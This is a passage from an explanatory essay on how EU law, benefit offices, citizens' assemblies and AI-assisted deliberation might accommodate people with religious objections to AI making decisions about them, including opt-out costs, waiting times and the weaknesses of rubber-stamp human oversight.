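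The best-known right to a human decision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The court also read the article as a general prohibition, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

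The protection is weakest for the benefit claim. Article 22 allows automated decisions that EU or national law authorises, as long as the law protects people's rights. It explicitly guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent, so a government can provide other safeguards for decisions authorised by law. German law lets authorities fully automate a decision if a statute permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. That would suit a believer who objects to machines judging people but not to machines applying fixed rules. It would not satisfy someone who thinks a sick person deserves a human's attention even when the rules are simple.

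The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that decide who may receive essential public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. The Act's preamble also reserves final judicial decisions for humans. The design requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, by up to 16 months for benefit systems.

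Human oversight seems to make AI decisions acceptable to most people. In the EU budget experiment, participants thought that politicians who approved an AI's proposals ran as fair a process as politicians who worked alone. But people who are told that a human approved a decision might accept it just as readily if that human signed the file without reading it. An official who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day could give the system descriptive legitimacy that it doesn't deserve. A religious objector who believes that a person must take moral responsibility for the judgement has particular reason to care whether the official read the file.

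A conscience opt-out would address her belief directly. Countries with military conscription have long excused people whose conscience forbids them to fight, and officials have had to decide who was sincere. A benefits office that offered a similar exemption would have to question sick people about their religious beliefs. It could avoid this by letting anyone opt out, but the cost would then depend on how many people did. Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year and a caseworker can decide 400. If 2 percent of claimants opt out, the office needs five caseworkers, and if 20 percent do, it needs 50. Keeping these caseworkers would also preserve some of the expertise the government would need to take the work back from AI.

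Claimants who opt out may also have to wait longer. Dong and colleagues chose waiting times for their US study from a realistic range, and in the fastest case the AI decided in two weeks and the public servants in eight. A believer with no savings could be unable to afford six more weeks without income. She would have the same right to opt out as a wealthier believer, but would find it much harder to use. Giving opt-out claims priority would solve this, but it would make everyone else in the human queue wait longer or tempt people to claim an objection they didn't have.

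Opt-outs for staff are harder to justify than opt-outs for claimants. A caseworker who refused to use the software on religious grounds would delay the claims of people who don't share her belief. The office could give her other duties, but a small office might have none.

Citizens' assemblies bring in objectors earlier. Their members, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, hear evidence, debate a question and make recommendations. Ireland used one in 2016 and 2017 to consider its constitutional restrictions on abortion, and the Catholic bishops' conference addressed it, among other groups. The assembly recommended a more liberal law, and in 2018 two thirds of voters supported removing the restrictions. Although the Church lost, it had a hearing and every citizen had a vote, whereas few rules about AI will go to a referendum.

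Choosing members by lot doesn't guarantee that small religious groups take part. If a faith makes up 1 percent of the population, an assembly of 100 people has a 37 percent chance of including no one of that faith. Organisers could reserve places by religion or invite religious leaders as members, but leaders and ordinary believers often differ about AI. Religious people appear to want wider participation. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, members of the public who were more religious put greater weight on the views of policymakers, philosophers of mind and the public when deciding whether an AI has subjective experience.

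AI could let many more people help write AI rules, though this may not appeal to people who object to AI. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that interview people and then argue for their views in a policy discussion. The 746 participants allocated a budget for AI safety in three ways: by joining the discussion themselves, by sending an agent, or by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent closed 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness between using the single AI and taking part directly, and 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction.

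In separate simulations, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence over the result when their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. The choice of language model also affected an agent's influence. A religious group that values humility and compromise could therefore have less influence than one that told its agents to be stubborn. Organisers would need to use the same model and instructions for everyone. They would also need to let a believer who thinks that no machine should speak for her take part herself.
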